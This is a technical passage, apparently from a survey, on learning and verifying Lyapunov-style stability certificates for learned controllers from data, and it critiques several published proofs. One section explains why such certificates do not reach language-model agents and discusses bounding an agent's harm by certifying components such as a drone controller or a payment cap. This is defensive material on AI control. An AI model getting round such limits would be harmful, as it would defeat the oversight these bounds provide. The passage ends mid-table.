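Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples from the square [−1.5, 1.5]² for the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator. With K_f = 3.46, K_φ = 5.20, δ = 0.0005, α = 0.0085 and M = 1.249, the required margin is 0.016, and dReal proved the condition with β = 0.02. The certified region of attraction lies inside a disc of radius 1.2 and is larger than the one they obtained from the linearization. The true region extends to about 2 in the first coordinate.

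The value of δ is half the spacing of an even grid of 9 million points, but the centre of a grid cell is 0.0007 from the nearest point. Using this larger distance raises the required margin to 0.018, which is still below β. If the samples were random, the largest gap would probably be about 0.0025 and the required margin about 0.037, so the proof would fail.

A second experiment, on a vehicle following a path, uses δ = 0.0001. The system has two state variables and an action between −5 and 5. Covering all combinations of state and action that closely would take almost five trillion samples, so the stated margin probably does not account for all the gaps between samples.

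No positive β works near the equilibrium, because V̇ goes to zero there. Zhou and colleagues therefore exclude a ball around the equilibrium and assume that the linearization is known and that its quadratic Lyapunov function covers the ball. If these assumptions are true and K_f and δ are correct, the certificate holds for every state in the certified region.

### Fitting V directly to trajectories

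Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, skip the model. They draw n starting states at random, record the trajectories, and look for a V that satisfies

V̇ + a(V) ≤ −γ

at every recorded time, where a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0 and γ > 0 is a margin. The error of V is the probability that V̇ + a(V) is positive at some time along a new trajectory, whose starting state comes from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − q over the choice of training trajectories,

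error ≤ C [k (log n)³ / (γ²n) + log(log(B/γ)/q) / n].

Here k is the number of parameters in V, B bounds the size of V̇ + a(V), and C depends on how smooth V is and how large its parameters may be. Apart from the logarithms, the bound is proportional to k/n. The parameter q is the probability of drawing an unlucky training set, and the error is the probability that V fails for a new starting state.

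The theorem assumes that all trajectories stay in a bounded set, that the starting states are independent, and that the states and their derivatives are known exactly. Some V in the chosen family must also satisfy the condition with margin γ on all the training data. This is impossible if a trajectory comes too close to the equilibrium, because V̇ + a(V) goes to zero there.

In the experiments, Boffi and colleagues tested V on new trajectories instead of calculating C. For a damped pendulum, they trained on 1,000 trajectories of eight seconds each, with the angle and velocity both starting between −2 and 2. They repeated this 30 times and tested each V on another 1,000 trajectories. The median upper bound on the error was 0.459 percent at 99 percent confidence, which is the bound that follows from no failures in 1,000 tests.

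A second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that recovers from a random push under a hand-tuned policy. Its state has 16 variables, and each trajectory lasts 0.4 seconds. After training on 50,000 trajectories, the median bound was 1.11 percent. In this experiment V only has to satisfy V(next state) ≤ 0.945V + 0.025, so it can stop falling at about 0.45. Both results concern a share of starting states, and neither experiment certifies a region of attraction.

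The scalar system shows the difference between most states and every state. Suppose starting states are drawn uniformly between −1.002 and 1.002. About 0.2 percent of them diverge, but a test of 1,000 trajectories has roughly a one in seven chance of missing them all. V = x² would then pass with the same bound of 0.459 percent. The bound is correct, but it does not identify the starting states that diverge.

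Boffi and colleagues also extend their result from most starting states to nearly all of them, under the stronger assumption that trajectories that start close together stay close together. If V fails on a small enough share of the starting states, every state away from the edge of the sampled set is close to one where V works. V then decreases along the trajectories from all these states until they reach a ball around the equilibrium.

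However, a small share of the volume can be a wide region in high dimensions. A ball with one percent of a larger ball's volume has 10 percent of its radius in two dimensions, 46 percent in six and 75 percent in 16. For a system with p states, shrinking the remaining ball around the equilibrium to radius ζ takes on the order of k/ζ^(2p) trajectories. Halving the radius in six dimensions therefore takes about 4,000 times as many trajectories.

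### Sum-of-squares programs built from data

A Lipschitz constant can also go directly into a sum-of-squares program. In *Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2025), each measured state xᵢ with velocity yᵢ restricts the velocity y that is possible at any other state x:

|y − yᵢ|² ≤ L²|x − xᵢ|².

These inequalities are polynomial in x and y even if f is not, so the program can require a condition to hold for every velocity consistent with the data. Several measurements together can narrow the range of possible velocities more than any one alone. In the scalar example, the sample at 0.28 allows velocities from −0.57 to 0.06 at x = 0.5, and the sample at 0.7 allows −0.64 to −0.07. Together they allow only −0.57 to −0.07.

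Khattabi and colleagues ask which starting states reach a target set at a fixed time T without leaving a larger set. They tested their method on a one-dimensional system with three to five measurements and on a two-dimensional system with 50. Their experiments compute outer approximations, which contain every state that some system consistent with the data could bring to the target. This proves that states outside the approximation fail to reach the target in the required way, but it does not prove convergence from any state inside. They also formulate a program for an inner approximation, which would give the guarantee an engineer needs, but they did not run it.

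The program is also large because including the velocity doubles the number of variables. For polynomials of degree ten, the matrix size grows from on the order of 3,000 with two state variables to over a million with six.

### Koopman methods

A Koopman method tracks functions of the state instead of the state itself. The Koopman operator maps a function h to its value a time t later along the trajectory, h(x(t)), as a function of the starting state. This operation is linear in h even if the dynamics f are nonlinear. Some functions, called eigenfunctions, are multiplied by e^(λt) over time t. If λ has a negative real part, the eigenfunction's squared magnitude decreases along trajectories, so such eigenfunctions are well suited to constructing V.

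For x' = −x + x³, the function x/√(1 − x²) is an eigenfunction with λ = −1, and its square, x²/(1 − x²), is a Lyapunov function on the entire region of attraction. The planar system x' = −x + 2x²y, y' = −y has the eigenfunctions y and x/(1 − xy), both with λ = −1. The sum of their squares is a Lyapunov function wherever xy < 1.

In practice one chooses a finite list of functions, such as monomials, and fits a matrix that describes how they evolve. The resulting V is only a candidate Lyapunov function and still has to be checked. Bierwart and Mauroy (2026), in *A numerical Koopman-based framework to estimate regions of attraction*, show how much this check matters, although they assume that f is known. Their rigorous checks work for systems with up to about three variables. For systems with 4 to 14 variables, they checked V at 50,000 sampled states. With well-chosen functions, V decreased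 at nearly all of these states, but its largest usable sublevel set contained only a small part of the region of attraction.

Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2024) work from data in *Learning Koopman-based Stability Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Systems*. For the Van der Pol oscillator, they recorded five-second trajectories from 100 starting states at 50 measurements per second. They fitted 64 monomials to these trajectories and used the result both to model f and to solve Zubov's equation for V. They then verified V with the same kind of margin as the 2022 method. For the two-machine power system, they used 2,500 starting states and replaced the monomials with networks that have random weights. The table splits the required margin into a part for gaps between samples and a part for the model's error at the samples.

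| Experiment | δ | Gaps | Error at samples | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, neural model (2022) | 0.0005 | 0.0054 | 0.0106 | 0.02 |
| Van der Pol, Koopman model (2024) | 0.0003 | 0.00208 | 0.000003 | 0.00208 |
| Two-machine system, Koopman model (2024) | 0.0001 | 0.00044 | 0.00039 | 0.00083 |

The monomials fit the oscillator almost perfectly because its equations are polynomial, so nearly all the remaining margin is for gaps between samples. But 100 trajectories do not provide samples within 0.0003 of every state. The starting states came from a square with sides at ±1.2, and covering it takes at least 20 million states with known velocities. The saving in data therefore applies only to learning the model, not to the proof. The certified region also extends beyond this square. Zhou and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the system is known to be polynomial, but the margin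 formula does not use that fact. A bound on the errors in the polynomial's coefficients could make the argument rigorous.

*Data-to-Certificates (D2C)* (Vaidya, 2026) computes certificates from trajectory data without first building a model. It replaces eigenfunctions with "supereigenfunctions", which satisfy an inequality instead of an equation. This suits stability proofs because the decrease condition is also an inequality.

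### Gaussian processes and safe exploration

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates the prediction's uncertainty, which is small near measurements and larger elsewhere. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses one to decide where it is safe to collect more data.

They assume that, with probability at least 1 − q, the true next state lies within bσ(x) of the prediction μ(x) for all states and actions at once. Here σ(x) measures the uncertainty and b sets the width of the interval. If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, then V at the next state is at most V(μ(x)) + L_V bσ(x). They check on a grid that this bound lies below V(x) by a further margin, which covers the states between grid points. If the check succeeds, then with probability at least 1 − q, V decreases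 at every state in the sublevel set. Unlike the guarantee of Boffi and colleagues, this one doesn't allow a share of starting states to be bad. The statistical risk is that the whole certificate is wrong.

Exploration starts with a policy known to be safe in a small region. The algorithm takes the most uncertain measurement among those whose next state is sure to remain in the certified region. It then updates the model and the policy, certifies a new region, and repeats. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the system never leaves the region of attraction during exploration.

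They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque, starting from a model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell. However, the theoretical value of b was too conservative for efficient learning, so they set it to 2. With that value, the interval at each state is right with high probability, but an interval somewhere on a large grid can still be wrong, so the experiment doesn't have the theorem's joint guarantee.

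### How the assumptions fail

Noise is a serious problem for methods that need velocities. Suppose someone measures the scalar system at x = 0.1 every 0.02 seconds, with random errors of standard deviation 0.001. The true velocity is −0.099, but estimating it from the difference between two successive measurements gives an error of standard deviation about 0.07, so about one estimate in twelve has the wrong sign. Boffi and colleagues assume exact derivatives in their theorem but calculate them numerically in the pendulum experiment. With a learned model, a known bound on the velocity error can be added to α. The 2022 Van der Pol certificate remains valid for velocity errors up to about 0.003, or less if δ is corrected as above. The Koopman method of 2024 avoids differences by integrating along trajectories, which tends to average out noise.

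A Lipschitz constant that is too small can produce a false certificate. Engineers cannot get a safe value from data alone, because the steepest slope between samples is only a lower bound on the true constant. In the scalar system, the measurements at 0.28 and 0.7, together with the equilibrium, give a steepest slope of 0.92. With this value as L, the sample at 0.7 would seem to prove that V decreases up to 1.09, although the system diverges from every state above 1. The 2024 Van der Pol proof uses K_f = 4.90, which is large enough on the square of starting states. But at (1.2, 2), which is outside the square and inside the region of attraction, the velocity changes with respect to the state at a rate of at least 5.8. The constant is therefore too small for any certified region that contains this point.

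Trajectories also provide little data near the boundary of the region of attraction, where it matters most. Those that start inside the region eventually move away from the boundary, so most measurements are near the equilibrium. For a damped Van der Pol oscillator, Boffi and colleagues learned a related certificate that shows neighbouring trajectories approach each other. With more data, there were fewer violations, and the remaining ones were at the edge of the sampled region. Starting a real machine near the boundary would provide the missing data, but the machine might not recover, which is why Berkenkamp and colleagues expand the region gradually.

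A guarantee for most starting states depends on how often each state occurs. Boffi and colleagues checked their pendulum certificates on a grid that included states the training trajectories never reached. The decrease condition failed at a median of 1.5 percent of the grid states, compared with the bound of 0.459 percent for trajectories from the original distribution. If no starting state becomes more than c times as likely as before, the share of failures can grow at most c-fold. In the scalar example, if the machine later starts only at the states beyond ±1, those states become about 500 times as likely, and V fails every time. A certificate for every state in a region remains valid under any such change, as long as the new starting states lie in the region and the system itself stays the same.

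## Certifying a policy that has already been trained

Most of the formal proofs so far concern policies that engineers designed or trained with the proof in mind. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize reward, and nothing in that process makes the policy easy to certify. Sometimes nobody may change the policy after training. For example, *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) considers a vendor who submits a finished policy to a regulator, who must judge it as it is.

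### The procedure

1. Write down the closed-loop model, including the limits on the actions and the time between them. State the claim, which may be convergence from a given region or only that the state never leaves it.
2. Find the equilibrium of the closed loop.
3. Obtain a candidate V.
4. Search for counterexamples with simulations and gradient steps, then run a verifier.
5. If the check fails, find out whether the policy, V or the verifier is at fault.

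Most reinforcement-learning algorithms choose actions partly at random during training. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) treats the trained policy as deterministic, because the policy takes only its most likely action at test time.

The second step is easy to skip because theorems such as the one Ledesma Martin and Pauli use assume that the target is an equilibrium. This assumption was false for the released double-integrator policy, and under a trained policy the state often settles near the target instead. If a policy pushes a mass of 1 kg with the force −x − 2v + 0.02, where x is the position and v the velocity, the mass comes to rest at x = 0.02, so V needs its minimum there. To find the equilibrium, one simulates the closed loop for a long time, then solves for a state near the end of the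 simulation that the closed loop leaves unchanged. There may be no such state. For example, a policy that can only push left or right at full force never lets the mass rest, and one can prove at most that the state stays in a small set.

For the third step, if the eigenvalues of the linearization show stability, the linearization gives a quadratic V that works near the equilibrium. To cover a larger region, one can train V with the policy frozen or start from the value function described below.

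When the check fails, a simulation from the counterexample usually shows why. If the trajectory does not converge, no choice of V will help, and the engineer has to claim a smaller region or retrain the policy. If it does converge, the problem is V, and the policy does not need to change. If the verifier runs out of time without finding a counterexample, the engineer still does not know whether the policy needs to change. One can then train a smaller network to imitate the policy and verify that, but the certificate applies only if the smaller network is the one deployed. A retrained policy also has to be tested again, because the old policy's test results do not carry over.

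### The value function as a candidate

Reinforcement learning often supplies a candidate for free. Write the reward as a negative cost c(x). The value function of a policy is the total future cost

J(x) = c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …,

where x₀ = x, the later states follow from the policy, and the discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1. Many algorithms train a second network, called the critic, to estimate J while they train the policy.

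Without discounting (γ = 1), J(x) = c(x) + J(x'), where x' is now the next state, not the rate of change. J therefore falls by the current cost at every step, like the total cost behind Zubov's equation. If J is finite and continuous and the cost is zero only at the equilibrium, J is a Lyapunov function.

With discounting, J(x) = c(x) + γJ(x'), and the change becomes

J(x') − J(x) = −c(x) + (1 − γ)J(x').

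The last term can outweigh the current cost. Rearranging shows that J falls exactly where c(x) > (1 − γ)J(x). The right-hand side is a weighted average of the current and future costs, so J rises whenever the current cost is below that average.

The system x → 1.004x, with cost x² and γ = 0.99, diverges from every start except 0, yet its J has the shape of a Lyapunov function. Each term of the discounted sum is 0.99 × 1.004² ≈ 0.998 times the one before, so the sum is finite and J ≈ 484x², which has its minimum at 0 and no other local minimum. However, (1 − γ)J is 4.84x², well above the cost. The state takes 174 steps to double, so short test episodes could easily fail to reveal the divergence.

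Discounting can also make an unstable policy optimal. Long and colleagues discuss the system x → 2x + u with cost x² + u², an example from earlier work by Romain Postoyan and others. The optimal policy stabilizes this system only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.3 the optimal policy lets the state grow by about 8 percent per step, because stronger action would increase the current cost by more than it would reduce the discounted future cost.

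J can fail for stable systems too. Consider

(x, y) → (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y)

with cost x² + y² and γ = 0.99. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every trajectory converges. But from (0, 1) the state first jumps to (10, 0.5), and J rises from 291.2 to 293.1 before it drops to 194.8.

Some rewards carry no information about convergence. If a policy receives a reward of 1 for each step that a pole stays up, all states from which the pole never falls have the same value, whether the pole comes to rest or keeps swaying.

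### Allowing V to rise for a few steps

Long and colleagues handle such temporary increases with a weaker condition, which they take from work on predictive control. A generalized Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

(1/M) [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x)

at every other state. Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states, and the weights σᵢ are nonnegative with an average of at least 1. They may depend on x. If all M future values were at least V(x), the left-hand side would be too, so V must be lower than V(x) at one of these states at least. From there the argument starts again.

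In the planar example, two steps with equal weights are enough. From (0, 1), the next two values average 243.9, which is below the starting value of 291.2. Checking one 2 × 2 matrix shows that this average is below the current value at every state, so the value function proves convergence without modification.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, Long and colleagues add a quadratic term to J and test the condition by convex optimization. In the example x → 2x + u, the one-step test proves stability for γ above 0.81 and the two-step test for γ above 0.62. With more steps, the threshold approaches the true value of 1/3. The gap comes from the optimization. J is a multiple of x² here, so it decreases whenever the state shrinks, and checking directly that J decreases along the closed loop would give the exact threshold.

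For policies from reinforcement learning, they start from the critic and train two more networks, one that corrects V and one that chooses the weights. They tested this on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, with M = 15, and on a cart that has to swing up a pole, with M = 20. The policies came from three common algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, but they left out PPO for the cart because its policy failed from some states. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled pendulum states outside a ball of radius 0.05 around the target, and at all one million sampled cart states outside a ball of radius 0.5.

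By the standard used here, these functions are still candidates, although Long and colleagues call this certification. For the pendulum, the condition must fail somewhere. Suppose the policy is a continuous function of the velocity and of the angle's sine and cosine, as an SAC network is, and holds the pendulum upright once it is there. The starting states at rest, one for each angle, form a loop around the circle. If the condition held everywhere outside the ball, all of these states would be close to upright after some fixed number of steps. The motion would have shrunk the loop almost to a point without tearing it, which is impossible for a loop that goes once around a circle. The random samples missed the states where the condition fails, which may occupy a tiny part of the state space.

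Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs only for policies they trained together with V. Using three steps instead of one raised the certified volume from 42.9 to 89.6 for a pendulum with a stronger motor. The volume rose only from 21.8 to 23.9 for a vehicle on a circular path, and from 103 to 114 for a planar quadrotor with six states. Verification took longer with three steps because the verifier had to bound several future states at once.

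The certified set also gives a weaker guarantee than usual, because a trajectory that starts in it may leave for up to M − 1 steps before it returns. The check ensures that the trajectory stays inside the training box during these steps, but it could still hit an obstacle there.

A generalized Lyapunov function with constant weights that average 1 can be turned into an ordinary one. For two steps with equal weights, W(x) = V(x) + ½V(x') works, because its change per step is the average of V at the next two states minus V(x). Long and colleagues give a different, incorrect formula in their appendix. In the planar example, their formula allows W(x) = V(x) + 0.01V(x'), which rises from 294.1 to 295.0 on the first step from (0, 1). Their main theorem does not depend on this formula.

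### Retraining until the proof succeeds: spacecraft docking

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) started with a policy trained by reinforcement learning and could change it. The policy controls a 12-kilogram spacecraft that must approach another in orbit while staying below a speed limit that decreases as it gets closer. The state consists of two positions and two velocities.

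Ordinary training produced policies that docked but often broke the speed limit. In 4,000 simulations, a network with two layers of 16 neurons always docked but stayed within the speed limit in only 30 percent of runs, and a network with two layers of 32 did so in 5 percent. For the proof, Mandal and colleagues used a policy with two layers of 20 neurons and a network for V with two layers of 30. These were about the smallest networks for which their training loop finished in reasonable time.

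Their V has to satisfy three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state;
- V is above 1 at every unsafe state;
- wherever V is at most 1 outside the goal, it falls by at least 0.0000001 per step.

A trajectory can then never reach an unsafe state, and because V has a lower bound, the trajectory must eventually reach the goal, a square 0.7 metres wide. The proof doesn't require an equilibrium, but it also doesn't cover what happens after arrival. The guaranteed rate of decrease is so low that V could take ten million steps to fall by 1, while comparable policies docked in 50 to 60 simulated steps.

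Learning such a V from scratch worked in only one of 25 runs. Runs succeeded more often when Mandal and colleagues used a rule to fix the values of V in the goal and on the unsafe set, so the network had to learn only the rest. All five runs then succeeded for starting positions within 2 metres of the target along each axis, and two of five succeeded within 3 metres. For 4 and 5 metres, every run timed out after 12 hours.

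They covered a larger region with a chain of policies. The second policy only has to reach the region that the first certificate covers, where the first policy takes over. Each later policy likewise only has to reach the region covered by the one before it.

| Starting positions | Policies in the chain | Total time, fastest to slowest run | Successful runs for the newest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
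| ±3 m | 1 | 1.0–2.7 h | 2 of 5 |
| ±5 m | 2 | 1.8–5.4 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±7 m | 3 | 2.5–3.0 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±9 m | 4 | 3.6–5.1 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±11 m | 5 | 5.7–9.1 h | 5 of 5 |

The totals include only the fastest run for each earlier policy, so they leave out the failed and slower attempts. The certificate in the last row covers five new policies and a rule for switching between them, while the policy from the original training has no certificate.

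For the same task, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) also tried k-induction, a proof method that works over k consecutive steps at a time. K-induction proved that the spacecraft docks under policies trained to be easy to verify. Reachability analysis, which encloses all the states the system can reach at each step, gave no formal guarantee.

### Leaving the policy alone and claiming less

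Song and colleagues keep the policy fixed and prove only that the state stays in a set. A verifier can easily check whether every next state from a box lies in the same box, but for most policies no useful box has this property. They therefore train an invertible network to change the coordinates until α,β-CROWN verifies that a cube in the new coordinates has the property. In the original coordinates, this cube is a curved forward invariant set.

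Song and colleagues tested 45 policies trained by reinforcement learning: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a pole on a cart and five for a planar take-off aircraft with six states. They found a forward invariant set for every one. An earlier method by Yang and colleagues found none, but that method normally adjusts the policy, and Song and colleagues had turned the adjustment off.

The sets for the pendulum mostly had about 70 percent of the volume that the experts had asked for. Those for the cart had between 4 and 150 percent, and those for the aircraft had between 0.016 and 0.025 percent. The aircraft sets span roughly the desired range of positions but fill only about 0.3 percent of the smallest box around them, so they must be thin and slanted or curved. An aircraft well off to one side is covered only if its speed and tilt closely match its position.

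This kind of claim suits a policy that stays near its target but never settles there. If the set contains no unsafe states, the claim also implies that the system stays safe for all time.

### Larger robots and cameras

The largest state space in the recent work on drones has ten dimensions. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a quadrotor's policy together with a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which neighbouring trajectories always approach each other. Training took under ten minutes and produced a verified ten-dimensional region. The check covers a whole box at once by testing 2ⁿ corners of a set of matrices, where n is the number of states, so ten states require 1,024 corners and 20 require over a million.

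Simpler flight models are still a useful test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a planar quadrotor for its Lyapunov stability benchmark, with a small neural network in place of the equations of motion.

Legged robots are harder because they have many joints and their feet keep making and breaking contact. *ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged robot to do a handstand on a moving platform, again with a contraction metric alongside the policy. The robot stayed within a circle of radius 0.8 metres even in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which were not part of its training. Policies from three other methods left the circle. However, the paper's failure rates are inconsistent. A table lists no failures in 2,500 episodes, while the text gives an average of 10 percent.

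The formal guarantee is invalid because its proof contains a sign error. Training penalizes violations only at sampled states, and a theorem is meant to extend the result to all states in a set that trajectories are assumed never to leave. The proof adds the desired contraction rate α in one line and subtracts it in the next, so requiring faster contraction appears to make the condition easier to meet. For the continuous-time system dx/dt = x with a constant metric, the theorem would imply contraction at the rate α = 3, although all trajectories move apart. With the sign corrected, the bound is always positive, so the theorem can never certify contraction.

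Certifying a policy that acts on camera images also requires knowing which images the camera can produce in each state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the camera with a small network that generates an image from the state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting. A verifier can then bound all the images possible within a range of conditions. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a simpler replacement that generates one image per state, so it leaves out changes in lighting.

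Akinwande and colleagues tested their method on emergency braking. They split the starting states into cells and, for each cell, tried either to prove that the car always brakes safely or to find a simulated failure. They settled every cell when they used an earlier generator of greyscale images, whereas the best previous verifier had left 38 percent undecided. With colour images and their own generator, they settled over 80 percent. These figures include cells in which the car fails, so a high percentage does not mean that the car is safe. The proofs cover only a fixed number of steps, and they apply to a real car only to the extent that the generated images match what its camera would see.

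### Computation and specification

Faster verifiers or smaller networks would ease some of these limits. The docking policies had 40 hidden neurons, but nothing in the theory prevents a certificate for a policy with 40,000, which would provide the same guarantee and only take longer to check.

Certificates are also limited in the properties they can express. Lyapunov functions express convergence, and related certificates express staying in a set or reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that does not fit these forms, in which a robot must keep visiting two offices forever, never enter a conference room that is in use, and go to the break room at least once. A robot that converges to any one place fails this task because it must keep moving between the offices.

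Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens, can express this task exactly. Software can translate the statement into a small machine that records which visits are still due. If the machine's memory becomes part of the state, a certificate can again show that progress never stops. This works because the state determines whether the robot is in an office, but many tasks can't be defined by such facts. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that safety is hard to define even for images. No simple rule about pixel values separates a safe distance from an unsafe one, and nobody has any rule for tasks such as "tidy the kitchen" or "be helpful".

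### Why this does not reach language-model agents

To certify a language-model agent that writes code, runs commands and sends messages, the approach described here would require a state, a transition model, a target set and a bounded domain.

The state is the least clear of these. The model's weights and the text in its context are known exactly, but what the agent does also depends on the files it can change, the servers it contacts and the people who read its messages. If the state omits any of these, it does not determine what happens next, or even the probabilities of different outcomes. If it includes them all, the transition model would have to predict what a website returns and how a colleague replies.

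One could restrict the claim to the text alone, where each new state is the old text plus one word. The domain is then finite but too large to search, since a text of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Verifiers for physical systems can handle infinitely many states because nearby states behave alike, so one bound covers a whole box of them. But similar texts can lead to very different behavior, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. A box of the numerical vectors that represent words also consists mostly of points that match no text.

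The target set poses a different problem, because a certificate can be valid but useless if the target is only that the agent stops. If an agent has a budget of 500 steps, V can be the number of steps left. V falls by 1 at every step and is zero only when the agent has stopped, so it proves that the agent always stops. The same proof is valid for a helpful agent and for one that deletes every file it can find. A useful certificate would need a target such as "the task is done and nothing else is damaged", written as a condition on the state.

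Certifying a small component may still be worthwhile. Suppose a language model chooses where a drone flies next. A simple program accepts a destination only if the drone's current state lies in the certified region for that destination, and a certified policy then flies the drone. The drone stays within its proven limits whatever the language model outputs, so nobody has to understand or trust the model. A hard cap on payments similarly limits spending regardless of the model's output.

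The guarantee then covers only the component. The drone may fly as certified but to the wrong house, and the agent can do harm by email without using the drone. Using a simplified model of the whole agent has a worse problem. For a machine, one can bound the difference between the model's prediction and the true motion and include that error in the proof. Nobody knows how to do this for a model that reduces an agent's behaviour to a few numbers, so a proof about the model may not hold for the agent. Certifying a component therefore makes sense when the harm in question can only happen through it, as with a collision or an overdrawn account.

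## Inferring what a learned agent steers towards

A certificate needs a known target, but a trained agent's target may be unknown, because training adjusts the policy until it earns reward without ever specifying a goal in it. An analyst can still run the agent and try to infer from its behaviour which states it steers the world towards.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) offers a definition that suits this task. An optimizing system is one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. In the terms used so far, the target set is an attractor and the larger set is its region of attraction. The definition treats an agent and its surroundings as one system and does not mention intentions. A building site with its builders qualifies, because the builders will replace a wall that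 someone removes. A billiard table with rolling balls does not, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

Flint's first example is a program that computes √2 by moving an estimate x in small steps down the slope of (x² − 2)². Where the program ends up depends on where it starts. From −1 it converges to −√2. From 0 it stays put, because the slope there is zero. From 20 the first step overshoots to −11.8, and the program ends at −√2. From 30 the steps grow without limit. Flint is therefore wrong that someone could overwrite the estimate during the run with any number the computer can store and the program would still converge to √2. The second attractor, −√2, is easy to overlook when one knows that the program is meant to compute √2.

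### From the definition to a measurement

A learned V could make each part of Flint's definition measurable. The lowest points of V mark the target set, its sublevel sets show where the system returns from, and its rate of decrease limits how long the return takes. The distance from the target to the edge of the region of attraction is the size of push that the system can always absorb. One way to get there is as follows:

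1. Choose the state variables, including features of the surroundings.
2. Record trajectories from widely spread starting states, and push the system off course during some of them.
3. Find the sets where trajectories settle or to which they keep returning, without naming a target in advance.
4. Estimate the region of attraction of each set.
5. Fit a V that falls along the recorded trajectories everywhere outside these sets.
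6. Predict where the system will go from new starting states, then run it from those states.

The last step addresses an objection in the essay *Defining optimization* that one could take any trajectory and declare its exact outcome to be the target. A target chosen this way can't be used to predict where a trajectory from the next start will end. The third step is the most likely to fail unnoticed, because random starts can miss a small region of attraction.

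### An example with two attractors

Consider x' = x − x³. Flint's program follows this equation in steps of 0.008 if we measure the estimate in units of √2. The velocity is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Let

V = (1 − x²)²/4.

The slope of V is −(x − x³), so V̇ = −(x − x³)², which is negative everywhere except at the three equilibria. V is zero at 1 and −1 and has a local maximum of 1/4 at 0. Trajectories that start at a positive x converge to 1, and those that start at a negative x converge to −1.

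This V has two zeros, so it is a Lyapunov function in the usual sense only on each side of 0 separately. On the whole line it is a complete Lyapunov function, which means it decreases along trajectories at every state outside the sets where the motion can recur.

An analyst who assumes the target is 0 will find that no V works. Any trajectory that moves away from 0 started arbitrarily close to it, where V would have to be almost zero, so V must rise along the trajectory. The linearization at 0, x' = x, confirms that 0 is unstable.

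An analyst who samples only positive starts will find the attractor at 1 but miss the one at −1, and nothing in the data will show that it exists. The function (x − 1)², for example, changes at the rate −2x(x + 1)(x − 1)², which is negative for every positive x except 1. If the analyst extends this function to negative states, they will predict that the system also reaches 1 from −0.5, which a single run from −0.5 would refute. Pushing the system away from 1 can also reveal the second attractor if the push is large enough. A push of −0.5 leads back to 1, while a push of −1.2 leads to −1.

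Many functions V fit the same behaviour. For x > 0, (1 − x²)²/4, (x − 1)² and (ln x)² all fall along every trajectory, but the first is lower at 0.5 than at 1.5, the second is equal at both, and the third is higher at 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the trajectories which of these two states the system "prefers". We also can't tell whether it prefers 1 to −1, because a V with a left-hand valley ten times as deep would fit equally well. We can recover the attractors and their regions of attraction from behaviour, but we can only order other states if they lie on the same trajectory. For example, V must be lower at 0.8 than at 0.5.

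### Finding the attractors of robot policies

*Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for the third and fourth steps that also works for trained policies. It divides the state space into cells, simulates short trajectories from each cell, and draws an arrow from that cell to every cell the system could reach, allowing for unsimulated states. Cells that can reach one another form a group. The groups in which the system can stay or return are the nodes of the Morse graph, and a node with no arrow to another node contains an attractor.

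Cutting the interval from −2 to 2 at −0.5 and 0.5 gives three cells, which are enough to find the attractors of x' = x − x³. After one unit of time, states that start in the right-hand cell lie between 0.84 and 1.06, still inside that cell. The same holds for the left-hand cell, with the signs reversed. States that start in the middle cell spread out between −0.84 and 0.84, a range that overlaps all three cells. The graph therefore has arrows from the middle cell to both outer cells and none leading back. It shows an attractor in each outer cell, without anyone having to propose 1 or −1 first. It doesn't determine where states in the middle cell end up, but smaller cells would narrow this undetermined region.

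If the arrows cover every possible movement, the graph can also be used in proofs. *Data-driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning* (2025) uses the Conley index, a topological quantity that can be used to prove that a region contains a set of states in which the system can remain forever.

The method needs little data for small systems. For a pendulum with a linear policy, it estimated the region of attraction with 97 percent accuracy from 120,000 simulation steps, while the Lyapunov neural network of Richards and colleagues needed 667 million steps for 98 percent. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains one network to compress the state into two numbers and another to predict how these change, and builds the graph in the compressed space. It evaluates how well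 the estimated regions predict success from new starts using precision, the share of predicted successes that did succeed, and recall, the share of actual successes that the method predicted.

| Policy | State variables | Successful starts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
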